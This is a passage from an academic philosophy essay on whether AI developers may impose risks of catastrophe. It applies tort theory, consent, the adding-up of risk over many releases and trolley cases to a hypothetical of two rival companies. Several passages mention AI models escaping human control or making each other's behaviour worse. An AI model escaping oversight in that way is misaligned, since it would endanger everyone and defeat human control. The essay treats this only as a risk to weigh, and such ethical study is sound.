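The proposals so far look mainly at the risk itself. Another approach compares the risks people impose on each other. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argues that an injured person is entitled to compensation if the injury results from a "nonreciprocal" risk, one that is greater than, and different in kind from, the risks that the victim imposes in return. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them was negligent. But a homeowner does nothing to endanger the planes overhead, so the owner of a plane that crashes into a house has to compensate the homeowner.

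Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on what other people are doing. In one of Fletcher's cases, a nineteenth-century landowner built a reservoir in mining country, and the water broke through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The landowner had to pay. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where reservoirs were common. He bases this view on a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later described the approach as Kantian and contrasted it with a utilitarian one based on whether the risk was reasonable.

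Fletcher says explicitly that violating the right to equal security need not entitle the victim to have the activity stopped, so he does not endorse the principle that nonreciprocal risks are wrong. Airlines, for example, may fly over houses as long as they pay for the damage. He calls compensation a "surrogate" for the security the victim has lost.

Compensation cannot serve as a surrogate in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. If a company may impose nonreciprocal risks only because it can compensate for the damage, it seems to have no permission to impose a risk of extinction. This extends Fletcher's principle well beyond the lawsuits he was writing about, and a critic could reply that a rule about compensation has no bearing on a disaster with no survivors. But it would be strange if companies had more freedom to impose a risk because the damage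 would be too great to repair.

Steigleder objects that the principle cannot explain why people may drive near pedestrians and cyclists who never drive. One could reply that the various risks people impose on each other balance out, but he thinks it is hard to know whether they do. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for the principle. He argues that it matters more how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity.

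### Developers and the public

The two developers impose roughly reciprocal risks on each other. Once both have built their AIs, Careful's gives Rival's staff a 4% chance of dying, and Rival's gives Careful's staff a 3% chance. Both companies also chose to enter a dangerous business, as two pilots choose to fly, so Rival is in no position to complain about Careful.

Careful's AI endangers a schoolteacher, but nothing she does gives Careful's engineers a 4% chance of dying. The engineers are in as much danger from the AI as she is, but sharing a danger that you have created does not make it reciprocal. If a pilot crashes into a house, the pilot's presence on board does not weaken the homeowner's claim.

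Rival's willingness to impose an even greater nonreciprocal risk on the teacher does not seem to help Careful's case. Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on what the two parties do to each other, and the teacher imposes no more risk on Careful when Rival is reckless than when Rival is cautious. Careful also cannot treat Rival's 10% risk as part of the background, as a landowner in textile country can treat the existing reservoirs. Fletcher's background risks are those to which everyone contributes roughly equally, and the teacher contributes nothing to Rival's.

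Reciprocity therefore works like an agent-relative rule. It concerns the relation between one agent and one possible victim, and Fletcher deliberately excludes the activity's wider benefits. The reduction in Rival's risk is such a benefit, so it cannot make Careful's risk reciprocal, though it might be an excellent reason for Careful to build. Slavny's two considerations, by contrast, conflict here. The teacher cannot avoid the risk and Careful can, but Careful's entry also benefits the teacher by making her safer.

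Gregory Keating, another legal theorist, puts more weight on what each side has at stake. In *Fair Precaution* (2020), he compares what people gain by imposing a risk with what others stand to lose, and looks for terms justifiable to both. If Careful were building only for profit, there would be no such terms, since it would be risking everyone's lives for its own income. But Careful can say that lives are at stake on both sides.

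Keating (2019) thinks this distinction is important. *Between absolutism and efficiency* discusses a New Hampshire case in which a power line snapped in a storm and touched a telephone wire, and the noise injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the company should have insulated the line or hung a wire basket under it. The court rejected this because either precaution would have made the line more likely to electrocute pedestrians. Some lawyers regard this as ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Keating disagrees, because the court compared one danger only with another and did not trade safety for money or convenience. Someone who puts safety first can accept that reasoning, and might accept Careful's too.

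In the New Hampshire case, however, both dangers came from the company's own power line. In choosing the safer arrangement, the company was reducing its own risk to others, which even a strictly agent-relative rule allows. Careful would increase the risk that it imposes in order to reduce the risk that Rival imposes. The principle that safety comes before profit does not settle whether Careful may do that.

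Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks comes closer to settling the question. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he assumes that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. This right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger you, but you may gain from living in a society where people can drive. Unlike Fletcher's test, this allows the risk one person imposes on you to be offset by benefits from other people.

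Careful easily meets the requirement of individual advantage, because the teacher gains more safety from the change in Rival's AI than she loses from Careful's. Careful therefore satisfies even the stricter of the two principles that *Risk Ethics* distinguishes. The collectivist principle accepts a risk to one person if it brings a greater benefit to that person or others, while the stricter individualist principle counts only benefits to the person at risk.

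It is much less clear that there is an equitable system. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends asking who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Careful's managers share the danger, gain both safety and income, and make the decision. The teacher shares the danger and gains some safety, but has no part in the decision. When two companies decide what risks eight billion people will run, the arrangement looks less like a fair exchange than like one company improving a bad situation on terms it alone has set.

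### Risking everyone's life without asking

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi arriving with a family at a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. A new AI model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but the possible loss is also vastly greater, and its probability is unknown. Häggström also counts it against Altman that the driver asked the family first, while Altman did not ask the people he would put at risk.

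Häggström compares a risk with an ordinary benefit, so his example does not directly test Careful's argument. For a direct test, suppose the taxi has stopped at the bridge and a truck with failing brakes is coming up behind it. If the taxi stays, there is a 10% chance that everyone in it will die. If the driver jumps the gap, the chance falls to 6.9%. If there is no time to talk, he should surely jump, and it would be odd for the passengers to complain that he had endangered them. If he has ten minutes, he should ask them first. If they refuse, or want to get out and flag the truck down, he may not overrule them just because his odds are better.

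Careful has more time than the driver to ask for consent, but puts far too many people at risk to get it from each of them. As we saw, giving each person a veto would forbid even driving. Häggström agrees that individual informed consent, as doctors practise it, does not work for projects that affect everybody, although any weaker requirement leaves some people without the right to opt out. He concludes that AI companies need collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw no such elections when he wrote in 2025.

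Collective consent would also change Careful's moral position in a way that better odds would not. If a legitimate public decision authorised the launch, Careful would no longer be choosing everyone's risks for them, and its AI could form part of the equitable system that Hansson requires. People who voted against the launch would still face a risk they had rejected, but the same is true of people who vote against a new airport.

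Voters would need to know what they were agreeing to, however, because people who would accept a 2% risk once might well refuse it as a rule for every new model. Häggström warns that if developers apply Aaronson's figure separately to each release, the risks accumulate. If each release independently carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, the cumulative risk passes 50% at the thirty-fifth release.

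## Adding up one agent's many small risks

Developers rarely stop at one model. Suppose a company releases one model after another, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If *n* acts each carry an independent risk *p*, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 100 releases at 0.1% each, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The forty-first release takes the total past 4%, the risk that Careful imposes with a single launch. If the models share flaws, their risks are not independent and the total may be lower, but it cannot exceed *n* × *p*, which here is 10%.

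If Careful may not impose a 4% risk all at once, anyone who sets a limit on the risks people may impose has to say whether another company may impose the same risk in 41 instalments.

### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raises the problem with a case that Tarsney retells. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier first. You believe that you should kill someone who is trying to murder others if that is the only way to save them, but that you may never kill someone who endangers them innocently. You can't tell whether either skier knows about the danger.

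Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but if you shoot both skiers, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, which is over the limit. Since ten lives depend on each shot, your theory implies that you ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, but must not shoot both.

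A lower limit would not help, since, as noted above, two risks just below any threshold can together exceed it.

Huemer calls the relevant principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and you may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like the bomb disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but will set it off by cutting both. It isn't paradoxical that she may cut either wire but not both, because cutting one changes what happens when she cuts the other. Shooting one skier, however, doesn't affect whether the other is innocent.

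### Judging each act alone

Tarsney's solution is to judge each choice separately. If you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both, and the combined 7.8% doesn't matter.

But suppose you could hit both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 7.8% risk, and it would be strange if you were allowed to kill both skiers only by using two bullets. Tarsney replies that you would still be making two choices, because you could have spared either skier. In a similar case, one button makes your phone send a friend a white lie, another steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, and a third does both. Someone who presses the third button makes two decisions, to lie and to steal, with one press.

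This reply fails if you can only hit both skiers or neither. Shooting is then a single choice with a risk of 7.8%, which is over the limit, so you must let all twenty people die. You may fire the bullet that kills both skiers only if you could also have shot them one at a time. Tarsney admits that this is very hard to believe, but argues that absolutists must accept something at least as odd.

The argument starts from the plausible claim that someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If so, a thousand people in different places may each do the same. Then surely one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that has the same effect as the thousand. Small steps lead from there to a case with only the master button, then to one in which exactly ten of the targets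 are sure to be innocent, and finally to one in which the agent knows their names. In that last case, the agent knowingly kills ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks the least bad option for an absolutist is to reject the step that removes the separate buttons. People who already think that saving enough lives can justify a killing may be willing to accept every step.

Judging each act alone would allow AI companies to impose very large total risks. If a release with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is acceptable once, a company may go on making such releases indefinitely, although by the 693rd a catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened. A company could also make a forbidden risk permissible by splitting a big launch into several small ones.

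Aboodi (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defends thresholds differently, by basing the constraint on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, but nobody faces a 7.8% chance. However, as the case of Huemer's soldier showed, a limit on individual risk can permit an act that is sure to kill people, if chance determines who dies.

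Even if Aboodi's defence works for the skiers, it doesn't help the company. Huemer points out that considering people individually does not remove the problem when the same person bears both risks. Every release endangers everyone, so each person alive can object to the whole 9.5% risk.

### Judging the whole course of action

Tenenbaum thinks that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. Suppose you may not fire a revolver with bullets in four of its six chambers at Mary. Then you obviously may not fire six revolvers at her instead, each with a bullet in one of six chambers. Her chance of being shot is about 67% either way, and spreading the same risk over hundreds of guns and firing them all would be no better.

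In a less violent example, an office worker brings a dog to work, knowing that one colleague, but not which, has a severe dog allergy. The colleague will be harmed only if the two of them get stuck in the lift with the dog, which is very unlikely. Then the worker gets a new job operating the lift and spends all day in it with the dog. Each journey is as safe as before, but there is now a significant chance that the colleague will eventually be harmed. The worker could have called harm on one of the earlier, occasional journeys a tragic coincidence, but can't say that as the lift operator, because the harm was likely to happen sooner or later.

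On this view, the company is not permitted to make all 100 releases, even if it may make any one of them. But it is hard to say which release it should cancel. Tenenbaum doesn't think there has to be an answer. He thinks the lift operator should adopt a policy of leaving the dog at home, and can make a few exceptions without doing anything wrong. This seems sensible in the lift case, but it is worrying for catastrophic risks, because a company could treat every release as one of the exceptions.

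Sometimes the acts in a wrongful series are wrong because the series is. There is little point in going to war just to shoot at the enemy once or twice, so if the whole war is wrong, each battle may be wrong too. The same would apply to a model that was worth building only as a step towards many more. But a model that earns money or does good by itself is more like one ride in the lift.

Huemer argues that limiting the total risk of a series of acts would forbid too much. Suppose courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of the permitted limit. Over millions of trials they will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so a limit on their total risk would forbid criminal justice altogether. Tenenbaum replies that setting up a system of courts is a different kind of act from holding a trial, and may be permissible even though it will lead to some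 wrongful convictions. He contrasts this with firing six revolvers at Mary, which he thinks is not importantly different from firing one revolver with more bullets.

An AI company would no doubt compare itself to the courts. It would have to show that its programme as a whole achieves something important enough to justify the total risk of 9.5%, and showing that each release was acceptable would not be enough.

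### Giving up the limit

The skier case is not a problem for the multiplying rule, which Huemer prefers to any threshold. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as much as *w* deaths. You may shoot one skier if 0.04*w* is less than 10, the number of people you save. You may shoot both if 0.08*w* is less than 20. Both conditions hold exactly when *w* is less than 250, so it makes no difference whether we judge the shots separately or together.

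The rule also implies that if one release does enough good to justify its risk, and the others do as much good at the same risk, then all 100 are justified. Tenenbaum doubts that people have to reason like this even about their own safety. Someone might reasonably cycle to a concert, then get a job at the concert hall and decide that cycling there every day for ten years would be too dangerous. A defender of the rule can reply that ten years of cycling also brings ten years of convenience, so if that convenience doesn't justify the total risk, the first ride wasn't quite justified either.

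### Training runs, releases and programmes

Anyone who keeps a limit has to decide what it applies to. Suppose the company trains ten models and releases each in ten versions, and all the risk comes from the releases. The risk is then 0.1% for each release, about 1% for each model and 9.5% for the whole programme. With a limit of 5%, only the programme is forbidden. With a limit of 0.5%, each model is forbidden too, although each release is still allowed. (If training is itself dangerous, perhaps because a model might escape before anyone releases it, a limit on releases would miss that risk entirely.)

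Lee-Stronach notes that defenders of fixed thresholds could say that one way of dividing conduct is correct, but that they would need a reason for choosing it beyond avoiding the paradox. Tarsney tentatively suggests counting a separate choice for each thing an agent can control independently. By that test, a company that can cancel any release makes a separate choice about each one, and its programme is never judged as a whole.

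It seems better to include the further acts that the company can expect to perform. Tenenbaum says that people who know they will perform a whole series of acts can't decide to ignore this and take the "short view of things". A company that raises money for a decade of increasingly powerful models knows that the next release will not be its last. Including expected acts doesn't settle every case, since plans change and companies may not know how many models they will build, but it stops a company from escaping the limit merely by dividing its work into smaller steps.

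An agent can similarly split the risk of a single act into parts small enough to ignore. In an example from Barrington, two military commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians, and both ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he can't ignore the risk and must not fire. Doris's has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people in it and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. An AI company would make the same mistake if it checked the risks of a pandemic, a cyberattack and a loss of control against the limit separately instead of adding them together.

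### Risks that came to nothing

Suppose the company has made 40 of its planned 100 releases and nothing has gone wrong. If it counts only the 60 still to come, its risk is about 5.8%. If past risks count too, it has already used up much of whatever risk it was allowed.

Huemer shows how odd it would be to add an agent's past risks to new ones. Suppose each juror may run a total risk of 5% of convicting an innocent person. A first-time juror could convict a defendant who was 95% likely to be guilty. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be about 99% sure, so two members of the same jury would need different amounts of proof. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, only because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

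*Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) discusses a related dispute about war. Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf think that a war starts with a budget of permissible harm, and that once this is used up, no further sacrifices are permissible. McMahan generally thinks that only what lies ahead matters. Lazar finds the budget view too severe. But this dispute is about people who have already died, so even someone who accepts a budget for deaths could leave out risks that harmed nobody.

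If the reason not to impose a risk is that doing so may turn out to be a killing, a release that killed nobody gives the company no reason to be more careful next time. A newcomer releasing an identical model would put people in just as much danger as the company's next release would. The company may still deserve criticism for having taken the earlier risks.

Past releases do matter in other ways. A model that people are still using, or whose weights they have downloaded, can still cause a catastrophe. A long record of releases is also good evidence that there will be more. Without that evidence, a company that only ever planned one more release would never exceed a forward-looking limit. But a clean record is very little evidence about whether the risk per release was as high as 0.1%, because even at that level the company had about a 96% chance of getting through its first 40 releases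 without a catastrophe.

### Three different sums

The acts discussed so far all belong to one agent. Their total risk is easy to confuse with the total risk that one person faces from everybody, or with the total risk that all agents create between them.

Suppose ten pilots spray crops on a thousand farms, with one farmer on each. Every pilot flies over every farm once, and each flight has an independent 0.1% chance of killing the farmer below. By comparison, suppose ten AI companies each make ten releases, and each release has an independent 0.1% chance of killing everyone.

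| What we add up | Crop-spraying pilots | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's acts | 63% chance that a given pilot kills someone | 1% chance that a given company's models kill everyone |
| One person's exposures | 1% chance that a given farmer is killed | 9.5% chance that a given person is killed |
| All agents' acts | More than 99.9% chance that some pilot kills someone | 9.5% chance that some company's models kill everyone |

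The pilots' three totals differ widely. For the AI companies, the last two totals are equal because every release endangers everyone, so it is especially easy to overlook how they differ from the first.

An agent-relative constraint gives an agent reason to add up the risks it imposes itself, but not the risks others impose. A company whose aim is "that I do not impose such a risk", for example, has to add up its own releases but not anyone else's. Huemer shows that if agents had to include one another's risks, each jury would have to allow for the risks that every other jury had taken, and would need more proof as other courts convicted more people.

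The farmers care about the second sum, since it makes no difference to them which pilot kills them. A government responsible for their safety should care about the second and third sums. But a rule that requires each pilot to limit the total danger to a farmer, whoever causes it, gives all the pilots the same aim and is no longer agent-relative.

The figures of 10% and 6.9% in the case of Careful and Rival are also totals across agents. Careful uses them to argue that building makes everyone safer. It can't consistently rely on these totals but ignore other companies' risks when they raise the total.

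### Small increases in AI risk

AI companies already make decisions in which small risks could add up. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how companies use "marginal risk", the difference in risk between a model and some baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the dangers of their most advanced models. At least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic, for example, said in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small.

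Williams and colleagues worry about a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company may reasonably judge that its own contribution to risk is small, but the contributions can add up to a large risk without anyone noticing. In their example, two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of control could together double the probability. The danger could be even greater if the models escaped and made each other's behaviour worse.

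The choice of baseline can hide how much risk an agent imposes. Suppose a company compares each new model with its last one and accepts any increase of up to 0.1 percentage points. Its first model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, its second 0.2%, and so on. By the twentieth, every increase has been within the limit, but the newest model alone carries a 2% risk, and the chance that at least one of the twenty causes a catastrophe is about 19% if the risks are independent. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would show how far its risk had risen, but the company would still have to combine the risks of all its models.

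In this example, one company makes all the increases, so an agent-relative constraint can prohibit the series. GovAI mainly worries about increases spread across many companies, where the constraint is much less useful. If ten companies each add 1%, each may be within its limit while the total approaches 10%. Williams and colleagues think this is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

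## Doing and allowing, and redirecting a threat or creating one

If Careful stays out, it allows Rival's 10% risk, whereas if it builds, it creates a 4% risk itself. Many people think this difference matters morally. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm.

The doctrine offers a simple explanation of why constraints are agent-relative. If A refuses to kill the stranger, A only allows two killings, whereas killing him would be doing harm. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, divides the doctrine into a limit and a permission. The limit is that people sometimes may not do harm even to prevent more harm. The permission is that they need not prevent all the harm they could, so they may spend money on a holiday instead of giving it to charity. Careful is eager to prevent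 harm, so only the limit constrains it.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with harms that are certain. Someone who pushes a boulder onto a person does harm, and someone who fails to stop a boulder already rolling towards a person allows it. In Unruh's version, the boulder has a probability *p* of rolling down the left slope and crushing someone, and otherwise rolls down the empty right slope. Whatever *p* is, pushing the boulder seems harder to justify than failing to stop it. So Unruh proposes that when two acts are equally likely to end in harm, there is a stronger reason against the one that would do the harm than against the one that would allow it. This leaves open how much stronger the reason is and how fast it weakens as the risk gets smaller, so people who reject the multiplying rule can accept it too.

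By this standard, staying out only allows a risk, while building imposes one. But Careful would impose a smaller risk, 4%, to remove seven percentage points of Rival's, and Unruh's principle does not settle whether that is permissible. The answer depends on how much more doing counts than allowing. Under the multiplying rule, the dividing line was 1.75 times as much.

One reason to think that doing counts for more is Fiona Woollard's argument that your body would not really belong to you if other people could freely do things that harm it. Unruh draws on this defence of the doctrine and extends it to risk, since raising someone's risk makes it more likely that you will harm them in this way. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* develops an obvious objection, that the distinction between doing and allowing does not matter in the right way to the people who may get hurt. Someone whom an AI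 might kill has little reason to care which company built it. Woollard's argument is strongest when an agent endangers someone who would otherwise be safe, and Careful does not do this.

### When the agent helped to create the danger

Careful merely allows Rival's risk if Careful had no part in creating it. In practice, Careful might have had a large part. Perhaps Rival trained its AI using methods that Careful published, or hired engineers whom Careful had taught.

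Unruh discusses such cases under the name "letting oneself do harm". In an example from Jason Hanna, an agent poisons a teapot in the morning, and the victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless the agent gives a warning. Suppose the agent can either warn the victim or save two strangers from drowning, but not both. It seems the agent should warn the victim, although this saves fewer people. Now suppose two people are going to drink the tea, and the agent can reach them in time only by running over a stranger on the road. It seems the agent may not do this, even though the agent will then have killed two people instead of one.

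Letting your own earlier act kill someone seems worse than letting someone die from a threat you didn't create, but not as bad as killing someone now. Unruh explains this by special obligations to people you have wronged or can foresee that you will wrong. These obligations take priority over saving strangers, but they do not entitle you to kill anyone. Unruh thinks they also apply under uncertainty. An agent who is only 75% sure that the white powder in the tea was arsenic may still hurry back to pour it away, even if that means leaving five strangers to die of poison that someone else gave them.

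If Unruh is right, a developer that helped to make Rival dangerous has more reason than a newcomer to reduce the risk from Rival, and should be willing to spend money or give up a commercial advantage to do so. But having helped to create one danger does not entitle it to create another.

Another of Hanna's cases resembles that of a developer that has already launched and is reconsidering. Last week an agent set in motion something that will kill five people. The agent has just pressed a button that will save them but kill one other person, and can now press a second button that cancels the first. Hanna suggests that anyone who thinks it was wrong to press the first button should presumably want the agent to press the second. Unruh is not so sure, because the five are now safe and the second button would put them back in danger.

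Suppose Careful has launched its AI, and Rival will keep up its precautions only while it competes with Careful. Withdrawing would remove Careful's 4% risk but raise Rival's from 3% to 10%. Perhaps Careful should not have launched, but also should not withdraw now. If Rival would keep the precautions anyway, Careful should withdraw, because only Rival's 3% risk would remain.

### Offsetting one risk with another

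Careful might also say that it makes up for the risk it adds by removing a bigger one. Whether this works depends on which risks can cancel each other out. Unruh considers two people who each try to keep the total risk they impose unchanged.

Clara has a phone app that tracks the risks she imposes. When she drives home after a night of drinking, she presses a button, and the app makes up for it by, for example, buying more fair-trade products or giving more to charity. Anna owns a factory on a river. She decides to release more toxic waste, but installs equipment that filters an equal amount out of the water at the same time.

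Clara's offsetting doesn't reduce the risk to the pedestrians she might run over, whereas Anna's leaves her neighbours in no more danger than before. Unruh concludes that an agent has a reason against anything that makes it more likely that the agent will do a particular harm to a particular person. Anna would therefore have a reason not to release the extra waste if she filtered the water on only one bank, since people on the other bank would be in more danger. She would also have a reason not to release it if she made up for the waste by cleaning the air, because her neighbours would then face a higher risk of one harm in exchange for a lower risk of another.

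Careful is like Anna in that the same people face the same harm, death. But Anna removes as much of her own waste as she adds, while Careful removes a risk that Rival imposes, and its own 4% risk remains after all its precautions. Unruh discusses only agents who offset their own risks, and remarks in a note on carbon offsets that stopping someone else from increasing a risk is different from reducing the risk from your own actions.

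Suppose that for every four barrels of waste Anna releases, she removes seven that a neighbouring factory released. Everyone downstream has cleaner water, and it would be strange for them to object. But one reason this seems innocent is that the waste mixes, and the harm depends on the total amount in the river. The dangers from two AIs do not mix like this. If Careful's AI kills everyone, they will have died because of Careful's AI, however much safer Rival's had become. On Unruh's account, Careful therefore still has a reason not to build. That reason would not apply if Careful were replacing its own old AI, which had a 10% risk, with a new one with a 4% risk, since it would then be reducing the risk that it imposes itself.

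### Whether the doctrine forbids doing almost anything

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing leads to an absurd conclusion. Their argument starts from how easily we affect who is born. Only one of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, and a few milliseconds' delay is likely to change which one. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, and some of them may conceive a child that day. Your trip may therefore lead to the birth of people who would not otherwise have existed, and those people will affect others. Over the centuries, some people will die in car crashes that would not have happened if you had stayed at home, and others will escape crashes that would have killed them.

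You have no reason to expect more deaths than rescues. But under the doctrine, you do harm if deaths follow from your trip, and merely allow harm if they follow from your staying at home. Deontologists also tend to think that saving one person does not make up for killing another. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar, but a low total will save someone's life and a high total will kill someone. Most deontologists would say you should not roll. But every trip to the supermarket is like rolling the dice many times, so it seems you should sit still and do as little as possible.

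A similar problem arises in writing rules for AI systems. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that a ban on causing any harm might leave an AI unable to do anything, since all its actions have some harmful later effects.

Unruh argues that although you can't foresee which harms will follow from your trip, you can foresee that there will be some. This is his answer to the objection that people are not responsible for effects they cannot foresee. We also can't set a probability below which harms never count. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that someone who is about to ignore a tiny chance of killing one person should think again on learning that a million people would die.

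Another response is that most of these harms result from other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader. A brutal dictator wants to buy weapons to use against civilians and will go to a less scrupulous competitor if the trader refuses. It seems clear that the trader should refuse anyway, even though the civilians will be no better off.

This example is uncomfortable for Careful, which also does something dangerous because someone worse would otherwise do it. But the trader's sale protects nobody. Suppose the trader's guns were so unreliable that the dictator would kill only 69 people with them, instead of 100 with the competitor's. It would then be much less obvious that the trader should refuse. Many people would still hesitate, probably because the trader would be helping someone commit murder, whereas nobody intends Careful's AI to kill.

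A third response is that staying still can count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, staying where you are looks like killing her. MacAskill and Mogensen think this case is unusual, though they admit they don't know exactly what makes it different from ordinary inaction.

Unruh's own response is the most relevant to Careful. Suppose a rock lies on the rail of a motorway bridge and will probably fall on the traffic soon. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann will have done harm. But she has not raised any driver's risk, and Unruh thinks this makes the reason against what she did much weaker than if there had been no rock before. Going to the supermarket is similar, because for any particular person in the future, your trip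 is as likely to prevent a given harm as to cause it. A weak reason against the trip remains, but it isn't strong enough to require you to stay at home.

MacAskill and Mogensen anticipate a reply of this kind and answer it with a case from Kamm. A town is considering buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town would be more likely to survive with the ambulance than without it, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh replies that the ambulance raises everyone's risk of one harm, being run over, and offsets this by lowering their risk of another, dying for lack of treatment. Ann's new rock, by contrast, raises nobody's risk of any particular harm.

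In this respect Careful is closer to Ann than to the town. If both AIs would kill people by escaping human control, then Careful's entry lowers everyone's risk of that harm. On Unruh's two ideas, Careful therefore has a reason not to build, because it becomes more likely to kill each person, but that reason is much weaker than if they had been safe, because each person becomes less likely to die. An important difference is that Ann takes the old rock away, whereas Careful adds a second dangerous AI and hopes that Rival will make its own safer.

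### Turning a trolley

The example of Ann's rock suggests that it matters whether an agent deals with a danger that already exists or creates a new one. The best-known discussion of this is about trolleys. In a case from Philippa Foot, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it run into five workers on the track ahead or steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Nearly everyone thinks that the driver may steer onto the side track but that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, although in both cases one person dies instead of five.

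Foot's explanation relies on the doctrine of doing and allowing. The surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die, and the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to help. The driver will kill someone either way, so he should kill as few people as possible. On this account Careful is like the surgeon, because it kills nobody if it stays out.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, raises a difficulty for Foot. Suppose the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track, where it will kill one person. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. Yet it seems he may throw the switch. If so, killing one person is not always worse than letting five die.

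A writer in the New Statesman (2025) explains the verdict by saying that whoever turns the trolley does not intend the death of the person on the side track. But Foot's case of the doctors and the gas showed that intention can't be the whole explanation. Thomson looks instead at how the bystander saves the five. He makes something that already threatens them threaten one person instead, and the steps he takes to do this don't themselves infringe that person's rights. In the footbridge case, the agent also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but has to topple a man off the bridge to do it, which infringes the man's rights even if he survives.

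Thomson changes Foot's hospital case to show why it matters whether a threat already exists. Suppose a ceiling is about to fall on five patients. The staff can hold it up with a machine, but the machine will release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. It seems that they may not use it. Now suppose instead that lethal fumes from the building next door are already drifting towards the five, and the staff can divert them into the sixth patient's room. Thomson thinks that they may. One patient dies and five live in both cases, but in the first the staff create a new danger, while in the second they only redirect an existing one.

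She calls this permission a "distributive exemption" and admits that she does not find it clear why it should cover only existing threats.

### Thomson's retraction and Kamm's reply

By 2008 Thomson no longer thought that the bystander may turn the trolley. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm 2013) sets out her new argument. Suppose the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. He does not have to give up his life for the five, and he might well prefer not to. But Thomson argues that he may not then force the person on the side track, who has not volunteered either, to make a sacrifice he refuses to make himself. Even if he cannot turn the trolley onto himself, he cannot decently force someone else to make a sacrifice he would have refused to make. Thomson therefore returned to Foot's view that the driver may turn the trolley, because he would otherwise kill five people, but the bystander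 may not.

Kamm thinks that people may sometimes impose harms on others that they would not accept themselves. For example, you could put a shield around the five even if you knew that the trolley would bounce off it towards someone else, and even if you would never have put up a shield that sent the trolley towards you. She also argues that Thomson's new view gives the driver too much freedom. Suppose he can avoid killing the five only by setting off a bomb that will stop the trolley, but a piece of the bomb will kill a bystander. Kamm thinks that he may not use the bomb, although he would be killing one person instead of five. So it can't be enough to ask whether the agent would otherwise kill people or let them die, because it also matters how the agent saves them.

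Kamm's principle of permissible harm explains the difference. It requires that whatever produces the good not cause the harm more directly than it produces the good. Turning the trolley saves the five directly, because it is no longer heading towards them, and the same turn sends it towards the one. The bomb's explosion, however, kills the bystander directly and saves the five only by stopping the trolley.

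Thomson's retraction weakens the case for Careful less than one might expect. She objects that the bystander imposes the loss on someone who gains nothing from the rescue. Careful's staff face the same 4% risk as everyone else, and everyone gains the same amount of safety. Her point about consent still applies, because most people have not agreed to either AI.

Kamm also thinks that even if the bystander may turn the trolley, the person on the side track may turn it back. So even if Careful may build, it does not follow that other people have to let it.

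### Which case building resembles

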